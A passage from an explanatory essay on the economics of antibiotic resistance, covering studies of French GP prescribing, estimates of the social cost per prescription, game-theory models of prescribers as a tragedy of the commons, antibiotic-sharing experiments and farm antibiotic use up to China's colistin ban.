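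Because resistance reverses slowly, a doctor's restraint probably won't restore a drug that has already lost much of its power, at least not within a few years. For the same reason, the harm from an unnecessary course can last a long time, so restraint is worth most while resistance to a drug is still rare.

### How French doctors respond when a drug stops working

Rising resistance also changes what doctors prescribe. Dubois and Gökkoca (2025), in *Antibiotic Demand in the Presence of Antimicrobial Resistance*, studied how French GPs treated women with cystitis, a bladder infection, between 2002 and 2019. Cystitis is useful for studying this because *E. coli* causes about 80% of cases, so doctors know which bacterium's resistance matters. French doctors also earn nothing from the drugs they prescribe.

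In the model, a drug's value to the doctor and patient depends on its price, its other features and the share of *E. coli* that it can still kill. By Dubois and Gökkoca's main estimate, if that share dropped from 90% to 80%, the odds of a doctor choosing the drug over any particular alternative would roughly halve.

Such estimates must account for the fact that resistance and prescribing affect each other. To do this, the researchers used sales of antibiotics for farm animals. These sales appear to affect resistance in people, and French campaigns changed them for reasons unrelated to women with cystitis. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a bacterium that seldom causes cystitis and found that its resistance had no significant effect on prescribing.

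The doctors' choices followed the resistance figures published for the previous year. Dubois and Gökkoca found no sign that doctors looked ahead by considering how heavily people and farmers had been using each drug. One would expect this of doctors loyal to their patients, who drop a drug when it is likely to fail the next patient. But it also means that they react after resistance has already risen, and that the drug they switch to comes under more selection pressure.

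Dubois and Gökkoca then simulated two policies, both starting in 2002. One banned treating cystitis with fluoroquinolones, broad-spectrum drugs that doctors need for more serious infections. By 2011, resistance to fluoroquinolones was only about one percentage point lower than without the ban. Some patients got third-generation cephalosporins instead, which doctors also want to save for serious infections. Based on how much patients and doctors valued having the banned drugs available, the ban cost them the equivalent of about €10 per prescription in the early years and €5 later.

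The other policy held the use of fluoroquinolones in animals at its lowest recorded level, and resistance in people fell by about four points. Doctors then prescribed more fluoroquinolones because the drugs worked better, and this offset part of the gain.

The comparison makes the farm policy look somewhat better than it should, because that policy covered all animals while the ban left most human use alone. Cystitis accounts for only about 40% of fluoroquinolone sales for people. The model's link from farms to people is also based on 337 yearly observations of individual drugs, and the researchers cite American work that found no such link. The simulations are more convincing about substitution. When a rule restricts one antibiotic, doctors still have a patient to treat, so they prescribe the next best drug.

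A rapid test would let doctors choose antibiotics more precisely. Dubois and Gökkoca estimate that a test for whether amoxicillin would work could raise the chance of curing bacterial cystitis from 92.3% to 96.7%. They also estimate that drug spending would fall from €6.78 to €2.38 per patient if half of suspected cases were bacterial, not counting the price of the test.

### What one prescription costs other people

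Economists have tried to put a price on the harm that one course does to everybody else. Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016), in *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, arrived at $13 for an American outpatient prescription, with a range from $3 to $95. About $9 of this is the cost of hospital treatment, which they worked out as follows:

| Step | Result |
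|---|---|
| Start with the yearly hospital cost of resistant infections | $41 billion |
| Keep 35%, the part due to resistance and not to the infection itself | $14.4 billion |
| Keep 20%, people's share of all antibiotics by weight | $2.9 billion |
| Keep 80%, the share of human use outside hospitals | $2.3 billion |
| Divide by 263 million prescriptions | About $9 |

More expensive drugs add $3, and hospital programmes to control antibiotic use add $1.

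Several of these steps are close to guesses. The $41 billion comes from one teaching hospital in Chicago, scaled up to the whole country. The third step assumes that a kilogram of antibiotics does people the same harm whether farm animals or people take it. If farm use did no harm, the hospital part would be about $44 instead of $9. Michaelidis and colleagues also treated all prescriptions alike in their main estimate. When they assumed that broad-spectrum drugs do twice the damage of narrow-spectrum ones, they got $17 for a broad-spectrum course and $9 for a narrow-spectrum one.

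Shrestha and colleagues estimated the cost of resistance per antibiotic dose from deaths and medical bills for five types of resistant bacteria. For resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in the United States, they added $5.9 billion in work lost to deaths and $114 million in treatment costs. They multiplied the total by 0.37, the correlation between antibiotic consumption and resistance for that bacterium, and divided by the 4.8 billion pills and other single doses that they assumed drive this resistance. This gave $0.46 a dose, or $4.64 for a course of ten. For a broad-spectrum penicillin, which they assumed drives resistance in all five bacteria, the total is about $6 per course in the United States and $7 in Thailand.

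The multiplication by 0.37 is hard to justify because a correlation shows how closely two things move together, not what fraction of one would disappear without the other. The ranges are also very wide. A course of levofloxacin in Thailand could cost others from $5.50 to $60, while a three-dose course of azithromycin there costs them less than a dollar.

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Most of Shrestha and colleagues' American total is work lost to early deaths, whereas Michaelidis and colleagues don't count deaths separately. Estimates also differ by country and drug. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier estimate for German hospitals of €15 for one day's dose of a third-generation cephalosporin. McDonnell, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, note that resistance grows at different rates for different antibiotics,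 so no single price could be right for all of them.

The largest uncertainty is how much resistance would fall if people took fewer antibiotics. Michaelidis and colleagues' assumptions imply that a 10% cut in human use would eventually remove 2% of the cost of resistance, while Shrestha and colleagues' assumptions imply about 3% to 5%, depending on the bacterium. Singer and colleagues more recently estimated that a 10% cut would prevent 38,000 deaths a year, about 3% of all deaths attributable to resistance. The similarity is reassuring, but the methods differ so much that it may be a coincidence. The Kronoberg results suggest that for some drugs the true figure over a few years is close to zero.

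Even a rough price for the harm each antibiotic course does to others helps separate the cases where loyalty to the patient does real damage from those where it doesn't. Gulliford and colleagues estimated that doctors prevent one case of sepsis for every 284 courses they prescribe to women aged 65 to 74 with urinary infections. If each course does $13 of harm to others, the total is about $3,700 for each case of sepsis prevented. At $95 a course, it is about $27,000. Most people would probably accept either figure to prevent an illness that often kills. For a sore throat without strep, it takes 21 courses for one person to feel better on the third day, which does about $270 of harm to others at the lower price and $2,000 at the higher one.

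## How loyal decisions add up to a shared loss

Even a rough estimate suggests that many antibiotic prescriptions for sore throats harm strangers more than they help the patient. But that harm falls mostly on people other than the doctor and the patient, so it doesn't restrain a doctor who thinks only of the patient. The damage depends on what other doctors do and how quickly the drugs lose their effectiveness as use rises. Mathematical models let researchers work out what would happen if every doctor acted purely out of loyalty to each patient, uninfluenced by fear, habit or income.

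Most of these models compare the socially optimal level of antibiotic use with the level at equilibrium. The social optimum gives the best total outcome for all patients, present and future. At equilibrium, no decision-maker can do better for their own side, such as a loyal doctor's own patients, by changing course alone. In a social dilemma, everyone is worse off at the equilibrium than at the social optimum.

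### Benefit multiplied by effectiveness

Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, describe the problem with the formula S(u) = I(u) × E(u), where *u* is the amount of antibiotic use and S(u) is its total effect on society's health. I(u) is the benefit to the individual patients who take the drugs, and E(u) is how effective the drugs remain once bacteria have adapted to that much use.

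The result depends on how steeply effectiveness falls. The table uses invented numbers, with 100% as the level of use that would be best for each patient if resistance didn't exist.

| Use | Benefit if drugs work fully | Effectiveness if resistance grows fast | Total | Effectiveness if resistance grows slowly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 95% | 57 | 99% | 59 |
| 60% | 80 | 85% | 68 | 98% | 78 |
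| 80% | 95 | 70% | 67 | 97% | 92 |
| 100% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 96% | 96 |

If resistance grows fast, the best of these levels is 60%, and going to 100% loses about a quarter of the total. If it grows slowly, patients may as well have everything that helps them.

Campaigns against useless prescriptions can only bring use down to the bottom row, where every remaining prescription helps a patient. To get from 100% to 60%, doctors would have to withhold antibiotics from people they could help. Foster and Grundmann therefore conclude that some patients may have to go untreated, and they suggest starting with mild bacterial infections that mostly clear up on their own. If the drugs were close to failing altogether, doctors might have to save some of them for life-threatening infections.

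Foster and Grundmann's conclusion depends on the shape of E(u), which nobody knows. Investment in new drugs and in hospital infection control could also make E(u) fall less steeply. Foster and Grundmann also leave out one benefit of treatment, that a cured patient stops infecting others.

Still, if antibiotic use at the level best for each patient affects resistance at all, the formula implies that the social optimum is at least slightly lower. Near a patient's best level, the last bit of treatment adds almost no benefit, so giving it up does the patient almost no harm and preserves some of the drug's effectiveness. The dispute is about how much lower the social optimum is.

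Foster and Grundmann compare antibiotics to the pasture in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. Each herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage to the grass, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought dividing a commons into private plots could solve the problem, but nobody can own a private share of a drug's effectiveness.

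### A game between loyal doctors

In a survey of 1,530 American infectious disease professionals, 96% believed that overprescription could lead to a tragedy of the commons. Colman, Krockow and colleagues (2019) cite this survey in *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance* and point out that nobody had proved the claim. They set out to prove it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

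The players are all the doctors in a population. Each sees patients with symptoms that may or may not come from bacteria, and each wants only to keep those patients from serious illness. The payoff takes a few steps to derive:

- A patient has a bacterial infection with probability φ. Antibiotics do nothing for the other patients, good or bad.
- An untreated bacterial infection does 1 unit of harm.
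- A treated one does *q* units, where *q* is the share of all patients with symptoms who get antibiotics. If hardly anybody else takes them, the drugs work almost perfectly. If everybody does, they don't work at all.
- A doctor who treats with probability *p* therefore expects harm of φ[pq + (1 − p)] per patient.

The payoff is this harm with a minus sign in front, which simplifies to φ[p(1 − q) − 1].

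In that expression, *p* is multiplied by 1 − q, which is positive as long as somebody goes untreated. So each doctor's patients do better the more readily that doctor treats, whatever the other doctors do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

If all doctors choose the same *p*, then *q* equals *p* and the payoff becomes φ[q(1 − q) − 1]. The product q(1 − q) is a simple case of benefit multiplied by effectiveness, and it is largest when *q* is one half. These are the payoffs when half the patients have a bacterial infection (φ = 0.5):

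| The doctor | All other doctors | Doctor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always treats | Always treat | −0.5 |
| Treats half | Treat half | −0.375 |
| Always treats | Treat half | −0.25 |
| Never treats | Treat half | −0.5 |

When every doctor treats half of their patients, a doctor who switches to treating all of them cuts the expected harm to those patients by a third. Every other doctor has the same reason to switch. Once they all have, each doctor's patients suffer a third more harm than when every doctor treated half. They are then no better off than if antibiotics had never existed, since treating everyone and treating no one both score −0.5.

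Colman and colleagues also worked out how prescribing would change if doctors gradually moved towards whatever served their patients better. The share of patients treated, q, then grows at the rate φq(1 − q)². From any starting share above zero, it keeps rising towards 100%, fastest when a third of patients get antibiotics and very slowly as it nears 100%.

The article mistakenly calls universal treatment a strict equilibrium, meaning that any doctor who changed course alone would do worse. When *q* is 1, the drugs have stopped working, so treating and not treating both score −φ. The mistake has little effect on the argument, because treating becomes the better choice again as soon as a few other doctors choose not to treat.

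But with a tie, even tiny side effects would change the decision. Suppose each course does harm *c* to the patient who takes it. A loyal doctor then stops prescribing more once φ(1 − q) has fallen to *c*. With φ at 0.5 and *c* at 0.05, this happens when 90% of patients get antibiotics, while the social optimum is 45%. (These figures are not in the article, but they follow from its formula.) The payoff at 90% is still −0.5. Side effects keep doctors from treating everybody, but only once the drugs have become so weak that their remaining benefit equals the harm from the side effects.

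The proof is sound for the doctors in the model, but it is less informative about real ones. Because the model's doctors can't tell one patient from another, the optimum is one half whether 5% or 95% of patients have a bacterial infection, which can't be right as medical advice. The model also leaves out the useless prescriptions that Jamrozik and Heriot object to, since every prescription in it has some chance of helping.

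The assumption that effectiveness falls in a straight line to zero is also weak. Colman and colleagues defend it partly by pointing out that bacteria mutate at a steady rate, but resistance depends at least as much on which bacteria survive treatment and how they spread.

### If resistance is only partial

Colman and colleagues say their main results would change little if antibiotics kept some of their power even when everyone took them. This is true only if antibiotics lose more than half their power in that case. The calculation that follows is an addition to theirs.

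Let *k* be the share of effectiveness that the drugs lose when every patient with symptoms gets them. A treated infection then does *kq* units of harm instead of *q*, and the doctor's payoff is φ[p(1 − kq) − 1]. Treating is still the dominant choice. If all doctors act alike, *p* equals *q* and the payoff is φ[q(1 − kq) − 1], which is highest when q = 1/(2k). Because *q* can't exceed 1, the best policy is to treat every patient with symptoms when *k* is one half or less.

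| Effectiveness lost at full use (*k*) | Best share to treat | Payoff at that share | Payoff if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| 80% | 62.5% | −0.344 | −0.4 |
| 60% | 83% | −0.292 | −0.3 |
| 40% | 100% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The payoffs are again based on half the patients having a bacterial infection. There is no dilemma in the bottom row because the patients gain more than they lose, even though each prescription still makes the drugs slightly worse for others. Even at 60% the loss from treating everyone is slight. Colman and colleagues reach the same boundary, in different notation, when they discuss the limitations of their model.

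Whether loyal doctors face a tragedy depends on the drug and the bacterium. Group A streptococci have never become resistant to penicillin, so *k* for that pair seems close to zero. Third-generation cephalosporins already fail against about 45% of *E. coli*, even though most patients with symptoms never get one, so *k* for that pair is probably well above one half. One course can involve both situations, because penicillin for strep throat also reaches other bacteria that can become resistant to it.

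### When treatment protects other people

In the game between doctors, an antibiotic helps only the person who takes it. Porco, Gao and colleagues (2012) also included the benefit of stopping an infection from spreading. In *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?*, they built two models in which infections pass from person to person and people choose how readily to take antibiotics.

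In the simpler model, people are healthy, infected with a strain that the drug can kill, or infected with a resistant one. Treatment sometimes turns a treatable infection into a resistant one. Porco and colleagues assume that the resistant strain spreads no more easily than the treatable one, since otherwise it would have taken over before anyone used antibiotics. If both kinds of infection last equally long, more treatment never makes the community worse off, because the fall in treatable infections makes up for the rise in resistant ones. At worst, the resistant strain takes over completely, and people are left with an infection no more contagious than the original one.

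The other model adds a mild stage that may clear up without treatment or turn into severe illness. The same drug treats both stages. Everyone treats severe illness, but each person decides how readily to treat the mild stage, aiming to spend as little time severely ill as possible. Treating a mild infection can stop it from getting worse, but if the bacteria become resistant during that treatment, the drug won't work if the illness becomes severe.

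The effect of treating more mild infections then depends on how often resistance arises during treatment and how well the resistant strain spreads:

| Resistance arises during treatment | Resistant strain spreads | Effect on the person treated | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Poorly | Helps | Helps |
| Often | Poorly | Harms | Helps |
| Often | Well | Harms | Harms |
| Rarely | Well | Helps | Harms |

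Only the bottom row describes a tragedy of the commons. In that case, treating a mild infection rarely breeds resistance, so the person treated gets most of the benefit, but the few resistant strains that arise spread widely. In Porco and colleagues' example, severe illness affects between 27% and 34% of the population, and the share rises as more people treat mild infections. A resistant strain that spreads almost as well as the treatable one can replace it entirely, after which treating more mild infections makes no difference to anyone.

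When treatment harms both the patient and the community, loyalty to the patient does not conflict with the public good. Patients who understood the risk to themselves would refuse the drug, so good advice ought to be enough to prevent the harm. In the second row, the community gains when people take a drug that is bad for them. Each person would like everyone else to treat mild infections but would rather leave their own untreated.

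These results are a reason not to assume that less antibiotic use is always better. But the models cover only the bacterium making the patient ill. They leave out bystander selection, so they probably make treatment look better for society than it is. They also assume that there is only one drug, that nobody becomes immune and that everyone mixes at random.

Doctors may also change their habits as resistance rises. *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use* (Chen and Fu, 2018) models a community in which prescribing becomes more or less common depending on how well it has been working. Chen and Fu assume that resistant infections are much worse than treatable ones, and that resistant strains spread less well when nobody takes the drug. Under these assumptions, the best prescribing rate for the community is the highest one at which the resistant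 strain doesn't take over.

If doctors react quickly, the community's prescribing settles at the optimum without anyone coordinating it. When they react slowly, they overprescribe until resistance is common, cut back until treatable infections return, and then start overprescribing again.

This is much more hopeful than the steady rise in Colman and colleagues' game, but real conditions look closer to the slow case. French GPs reacted to figures that were a year old, and the doctors in Kronoberg who cut back saw hardly any improvement to learn from. The model also leaves out uncertainty about whether a patient has a bacterial infection, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

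### Doctors who care about their future patients

The doctors in Colman and colleagues' game ignore the future, which seems unfair to a family doctor who expects to see the same people for thirty years. In *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse*, Diamant, Baruch and colleagues (2021) asked whether the problem disappears if each doctor is loyal to all their own patients, including those who haven't fallen ill yet.

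Their game has two doctors, who each see one patient per period. Before deciding whether to prescribe the antibiotic, a doctor learns the probability that the patient has a bacterial infection. Each use permanently makes the drug slightly less effective for both doctors.

These doctors no longer treat everyone, because a dose used today is unavailable to their own later patients. But Diamant and colleagues prove that, while plenty of effectiveness remains, the doctors still use more antibiotics than is socially optimal. The reason is that each doctor's restraint also benefits the other doctor's patients.

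Suppose two doctors share a supply of an antibiotic. A patient today has a 50% chance of a bacterial infection, and a dose saved now will eventually go to someone with a 90% chance. A planner who cared about everybody would save it. But half the time the saved dose will go to the other doctor's patient, so the first doctor sees only a 45% chance that it will treat an infection in a patient of their own, and treats today's patient instead. With ten doctors, that chance would fall to 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show why doctors would have to care about one another's patients as well as take a longer view.

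In this model's social optimum, while the drug is still very effective, doctors treat only patients who almost certainly have a bacterial infection. This extreme rule follows from assuming that delaying treatment does no harm, that all bacterial infections are equally serious and that effectiveness never recovers. It would be dangerous for suspected sepsis. The finding that doctors overuse the drug doesn't depend on the rule being so extreme, because the overuse comes from each doctor sharing the benefit of restraint with the others.

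### How less information could support restraint

Diamant and colleagues also propose the unusual remedy of giving doctors less precise information. In their example, nearly everyone with a temperature of at least 39 °C has a bacterial infection, and the best policy is to treat only those patients. A doctor who sees a patient with 38.9 °C knows that this person is almost as likely to be infected, and so is strongly tempted to make an exception. If the thermometer showed only "high" or "low", the doctor couldn't distinguish this patient from others with temperatures from 36 to 38.9 °C. Most people in that group don't have a bacterial infection, so a loyal doctor would have much less reason to treat.

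Let *p*<sub>H</sub> be the chance of a bacterial infection in the "high" group and *p*<sub>L</sub> the chance in the "low" group. Diamant and colleagues prove that treating only the "high" group is an equilibrium, however much effectiveness is left, if and only if

*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub> ≥ P(B),

where P(B) is the chance of a bacterial infection among all patients together. The two groups have to differ by at least as much as the overall risk.

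Suppose 20% of patients are "high", with an 80% chance of a bacterial infection, and the rest are "low", with a 10% chance. The overall risk is 24% and the difference is 70 points, so the condition holds easily. If instead half the patients have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance, the overall risk is 50% and the difference is only 20 points, so the doctors would go back to treating everyone.

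The condition comes from the point where only one dose's worth of effectiveness remains, because restraint is hardest to sustain then. In the example with a 20% "high" group, a doctor with a "low" patient can use the last dose now, with a 10% chance that it will help. If both doctors wait instead, the dose survives and may later go to one of the first doctor's own "high" patients. Waiting is worth about 36%, so the doctor waits.

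This gets much harder with more doctors. If the article's calculation is extended to ten doctors sharing the last dose, waiting is worth only about 2.4% to each, and all ten would rather treat their "low" patients. Diamant and colleagues point out that a "player" can also be a hospital or a country whose doctors follow common guidelines. The remedy is more plausible for a few large institutions than for thousands of separate doctors, but institutions that can impose guidelines need it less.

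To test whether the condition holds for real patients, Diamant and colleagues used records of 1,202 children under two in an Israeli hospital. All had a lung infection caused by a common virus, and 235 also had bacterial pneumonia. A computer model estimated each child's chance of also having bacterial pneumonia. The condition held for any cut-off of 54.6% or higher, but no doctor took part, so this is not evidence that anyone would prescribe less.

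Doctors could also learn more than the label shows by examining the child. The remedy works by hiding the exact probability, which matters to the patient. A child with a 50% chance of pneumonia would go untreated because the doctor had seen only the word "low". A doctor who knew about the arrangement might well feel obliged to ask for the exact figure.

Doctors already commonly use coarse scores in other ways. For example, they add up points for a patient's symptoms to judge whether a sore throat is likely to be strep. Diamant and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that doctors who learn exact probabilities don't necessarily make better use of antibiotics, perhaps because they think in terms such as "mildly sick" anyway.

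### Choosing between a broad and a narrow drug

The doctor treating the woman with the suspected kidney infection must choose which antibiotic to give. The same reasoning applies if the broad-spectrum drug works against more strains and each use reduces its effectiveness for everyone. If the doctor is loyal to his or her own present and future patients, those patients get all the benefit of using the broad drug as the safer choice today, but only a share of the benefit of preserving it. So if doctors depart from the social optimum, they use the broad drug too much. This assumes that the broad drug's effectiveness is the scarcer resource, which is usually why doctors want to save it.

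When more doctors prescribe independently, a smaller share of the later harm from resistance falls on each doctor's own patients, so each has more reason to prescribe the broad-spectrum drug. A hospital that sets one policy for all its doctors takes more of that harm into account than they would if each decided alone, though it may still ignore patients elsewhere.

Better tests could help even if they can't identify the bacterium for certain. If a quick test separated patients who probably have a resistant strain from those who probably don't, the narrow drug would be less risky for the second group. This is consistent with the case for coarser information, because in both situations a doctor is more willing to hold back when the patients labelled "low" really are at low risk.

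### How people behave in antibiotic games

All these models assume that people do whatever is best for their own side. Psychologists have tested that assumption with games that volunteers play for money. In *Behavioral determinants of antibiotic resistance*, Böhm, Holtmann-Klenner and colleagues (2022) designed a game in which players share a limited supply of an imaginary antibiotic. In a laboratory experiment with 272 people in Germany, players used a substantial amount of the drug for mild illness, but they used less when they knew how much the other player was taking.

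In *Promoting prosociality toward future generations in antibiotic intake*, Santana, Korn and colleagues (2023) adapted the game for 996 people online. In the basic version, two players earn money by typing and share 20 doses over 20 rounds. Each player falls ill every round, mildly half the time and severely the other half. A mildly ill player is paid for one typing task and a severely ill player for none. Taking a dose restores full pay, for four tasks, in that round, but the drug stops working once the pair has used all 20 doses.

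By a rough calculation from these rules, a player can expect pay for this many tasks over the whole game:

| | Partner takes it only for severe illness | Partner takes it every round |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes it only for severe illness | 50 | about 37 |
| Player takes it every round | about 57 | about 45 |

A player earns more by taking the drug every round, whatever the partner does, but if both do so they earn 45 each instead of 50. Purely selfish players would therefore take it for every mild illness. The dilemma did lead people to overuse the drug, but much less than the theory predicts. Across the whole experiment, they took it in only about 1.5 of every 5 mild illnesses, and in 4.5 of every 5 severe ones.

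In another version, two players had 20 doses for only 10 rounds, and any they left went to a later pair. They had enough to treat all their own illnesses, so they had no selfish reason to save any. They still left more than 7 doses, using 12.7 on average, but the next pair would need 10 to treat all their severe illnesses. Pairs who shared the consequences themselves used slightly fewer doses, 12.1, over the same number of rounds.

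Some of the players whose leftovers went to a later pair first listened to a recording of a mother describing what resistance had done to her baby, then wrote about how the later players might feel. These players used 11.4 doses. Santana and colleagues call these effects small and acknowledge that empathy may not fully explain them, because the recording also taught people about resistance.

The players showed more restraint than the models predict, but doctors may not. The players gave up their own money, while a doctor who withholds a useful drug gives up some of a patient's health. Many people who are generous with their own belongings would hesitate to give away what belongs to someone in their care. An experiment closer to medicine would have each player decide for somebody else, who would receive the payment.

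The newest version of the game separates useful treatment from useless treatment. In *Using a decision support tool to reduce inappropriate antibiotic use*, Sievert, Gross and colleagues (2026) gave players an imaginary ear infection and a delayed prescription. A player with an untreated infection lost 4 points a round. The antibiotic stopped this loss if the infection was bacterial but not if it was viral. Either way, a player who took it lost 0.2 points a round to side effects, and everyone in the game lost 0.04 points a round for each person taking it.

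Treating a bacterial infection therefore gains the player about 3.8 points a round, which is less than the total harm to the group once there are more than about 95 players. The researchers chose numbers that create this dilemma, and the real harm to others is far less certain. Taking the drug for a viral infection is a mistake even for a selfish player.

All 663 people in the main analysis had the viral infection but had to work this out from their symptoms. Those who saw a World Health Organization leaflet about antibiotics used the drug less than those who didn't. The leaflet helped people avoid a drug that would do them no good, but the experiment didn't test whether people with a bacterial infection would also forgo it, even to their own detriment, to protect everyone else.

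## Antibiotics on farms

The volunteers in the antibiotic games made decisions about their own money, so they were more like farmers than doctors. A farmer who puts an antibiotic in the feed usually owns the pigs, pays for the drug and keeps any profit from using it. In that respect, the farmer resembles the herder in Hardin's tragedy of the commons much more than a loyal doctor does.

### Whom farmers and vets serve

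Many farmers care about their animals, but the farm's interests often differ from the animals'. A cow with an infected udder suffers whether or not she is worth treating. A chicken worth a few euros doesn't justify a vet's visit, and a farmer may slaughter a sick pig because that costs less than curing it. An antibiotic that only makes a healthy animal grow faster brings it to slaughter sooner. So a person who gives farm animals antibiotics is usually acting for the farm business rather than the herd, and a farmer who owns the business is acting on their own behalf.

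A vet is the farmer's agent, because the farmer hires the vet and relies on their judgement. But vets also make promises to others. New vets in Britain accept responsibilities to the public as well as to clients, and promise that "above all" they will work for the health and welfare of the animals in their care. American vets swear to use their skills "for the benefit of society" and to promote public health. Vets therefore qualify into the double agent role that Marcia Angell wanted doctors to refuse.

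In practice the farmer has more influence over the vet than the public does, because the farmer pays the bill and can call another vet. In many countries vets also earn money from the drugs they prescribe, as the doctors in the Chinese hospitals did.

The claim about loyalty fits best when a vet prescribes for sick animals at the farmer's request. The drug helps the animals and the client, while strangers bear the risk. The claim hardly fits growth promotion, where no animal is ill and, in some countries, the farmer can buy medicated feed without consulting a vet. It also fits poorly in the American chicken industry, where a company usually owns the birds and supplies the feed, and the farmer who raises them has little say over what the feed contains.

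### What farmers gain from antibiotics

Farmers use antibiotics in four ways:

| Use | Which animals get the drug | What the farmer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Growth promotion | Healthy animals, at low doses over long periods | Slightly more meat from the same feed |
| Prevention | Healthy animals at risk, such as piglets that have just left the sow | Fewer outbreaks, and sometimes the option of keeping animals closer together |
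| Group treatment | A whole pen or flock after a few animals fall ill | A smaller outbreak, with little labour |
| Individual treatment | Sick animals | The value of each animal that recovers |

The gain from growth promotion is small. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2015 that it raised productivity by about 1% to 3%. An expert panel convened by the WHO to review Denmark's ban on growth promoters estimated that the ban cost about €1 per pig, or roughly 1% of production costs. For chickens, the panel found no net cost, because farmers saved about as much on the drugs as they spent on extra feed.

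A farmer who sells 10,000 pigs a year and gains €1 per pig from growth promoters loses €10,000 a year by stopping alone, because the price of pork stays the same. If every farmer has to stop, the price can rise slightly and cover much of the loss. A farmer might therefore reasonably support a ban but keep using the drugs until it takes effect. The same reasoning explains why farmers under a ban want it to cover imported meat too.

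Treatment is worth much more to the farmer, though its value varies too widely to give a single useful figure. Treating the whole group is often the only practical option, because nobody can examine 20,000 chickens one at a time. The farmer puts the drug in their water, and thousands of healthy birds drink it along with the sick ones. As with empirical treatment in a clinic, some recipients turn out not to have needed the drug, but on a farm they may be the great majority.

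Preventive use is the hardest to judge. It can spare animals a painful disease, but it can also make up for crowded sheds, poor hygiene or taking piglets from the sow too early. The farmer could often prevent the same disease by changing those conditions, at greater expense. Preventive use also overlaps with growth promotion, because a low dose of the same drug in the same feed can do both. A farmer who loses the right to use a drug for growth may be able to keep using it by calling it prevention.

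*Quantifying the Relationship between Antibiotic Use in Food-Producing Animals and Antibiotic Resistance* points out that farms with poor sanitation and weak protection against disease may depend more on antibiotics. It also notes that using less could hurt rural incomes soon, while any benefit to human health would come later.

### How much human resistance comes from farms

If many resistant bacteria reach people through meat, manure and contact with animals, people should carry fewer of them where farmers use fewer antibiotics.

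The WHO commissioned a review to find out whether restricting antibiotics on farms reduces resistance. *Restricting the use of antibiotics in food-producing animals* (Tang, Caffrey and colleagues, 2017) covers 181 studies of farms that had cut their use through bans, voluntary reductions or organic farming. In animals, resistance was typically 10 to 15 percentage points lower where farms restricted antibiotics. Only 21 studies measured resistance in people. The researchers could combine 13 of these, and resistance was 24 points lower in the groups linked to farms that restricted antibiotics, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 42 points. If half the people in the comparison group carried resistant bacteria, a 24-point difference would mean that about a quarter of the other group did.

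The 24-point difference is a poor guide to the general public, because more than half of the human studies covered farm workers and their households. The difference was 29 points among farm workers and 9 among people with no direct contact with livestock. We would expect a larger difference among farm workers if bacteria pass from animals to people, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that the gap between them could be due to chance.

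Most of the studies were also weak. Nearly half of the animal studies involved organic farms, which tend to differ from conventional ones in other ways, such as how much space the animals have. Only 4 of the 21 human studies adequately adjusted for other differences between the groups. The animal studies that did adjust found a gap of 10 points, compared with 16 in those that didn't.

The size of the gap also depended on the drug. In *E. coli* and related bacteria from animal droppings, resistance to tetracyclines, an old family of drugs that farmers use heavily, was 16 points lower on restricted farms. Resistance to cephalosporins and quinolones, which doctors are keener to protect, was only about 1 point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

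Some economists think farms contribute little to resistance in people. In *Preventing the Spread of Antibiotic Resistance*, Adda compared American states from 1996 to 2015, using data on 15 kinds of bacteria and 13 families of antibiotics and controlling for lasting differences between states and nationwide trends. A typical increase in human prescriptions (one standard deviation) raised resistance the following year by about 0.5 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in animal use raised it by 0.06 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adda concludes that human prescriptions are the main cause of resistance and deserve more of policymakers' attention.

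The finding about prescriptions is solid, but the one about farms is less so. The uncertainty range for animal use runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.5, so farms could matter about as much as prescriptions. Without direct records of farm use in each state, Adda estimated it from the number of animals and national sales. Errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect. The data also include tuberculosis and gonorrhoea, which people catch almost entirely from other people. Americans also eat meat from other states, so comparing states will miss much of the resistance that travels in food.

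Denmark keeps much better records. Emes, Belay and Knight (2024), in *The contribution of animal antibiotic use to antibiotic resistance in human infections*, compared antibiotic sales for each kind of animal with resistance in human samples from 2010 to 2020. In the models with significant results, animal use accounted for 19% to 44% of the variation in human resistance. Those percentages measure how closely resistance followed animal use, not the share of resistant infections that came from farms.

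The data were also thin, with only 48 cases in which the researchers had both figures for the same drug and year. More resistance in people was associated with use in cattle, which received 7% of the antibiotics, but not with use in pigs, which received 78%. That pattern has no obvious biological explanation, so it may come from the small sample. The bacteria were mostly *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, which people often catch from food. The link with farms is presumably weaker for bacteria that spread mainly between people.

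Other research suggests that farms play a larger role. Emes and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries by Rahman and Hollis, which found that human use and farm use each added to resistance in both people and animals. The French simulations of a limit on farm fluoroquinolones also suggest a larger role. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of human deaths that farms cause. The evidence suggests that this share is well below animals' share of antibiotic use by weight and varies widely between drugs.

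### Colistin in China

The farm contribution is easier to see with colistin. Doctors outside China keep it as a last resort against bacteria that resist nearly every other antibiotic, but Chinese farmers used it to make pigs and chickens grow faster. Researchers then discovered a gene, *mcr-1*, that protects bacteria from colistin and can pass between them on a plasmid. The Chinese government banned colistin as a growth promoter from 30 April 2017.

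Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli*, put together national figures from before and after the ban:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colistin feed additive produced | 27,170 tonnes (2015) | 2,497 tonnes (2018) |
| Pig samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 34.0% (2015–16) | 5.1% (2017–18) |
| Chicken samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 18.1% (2015–16) | 5.0% (2017–18) |
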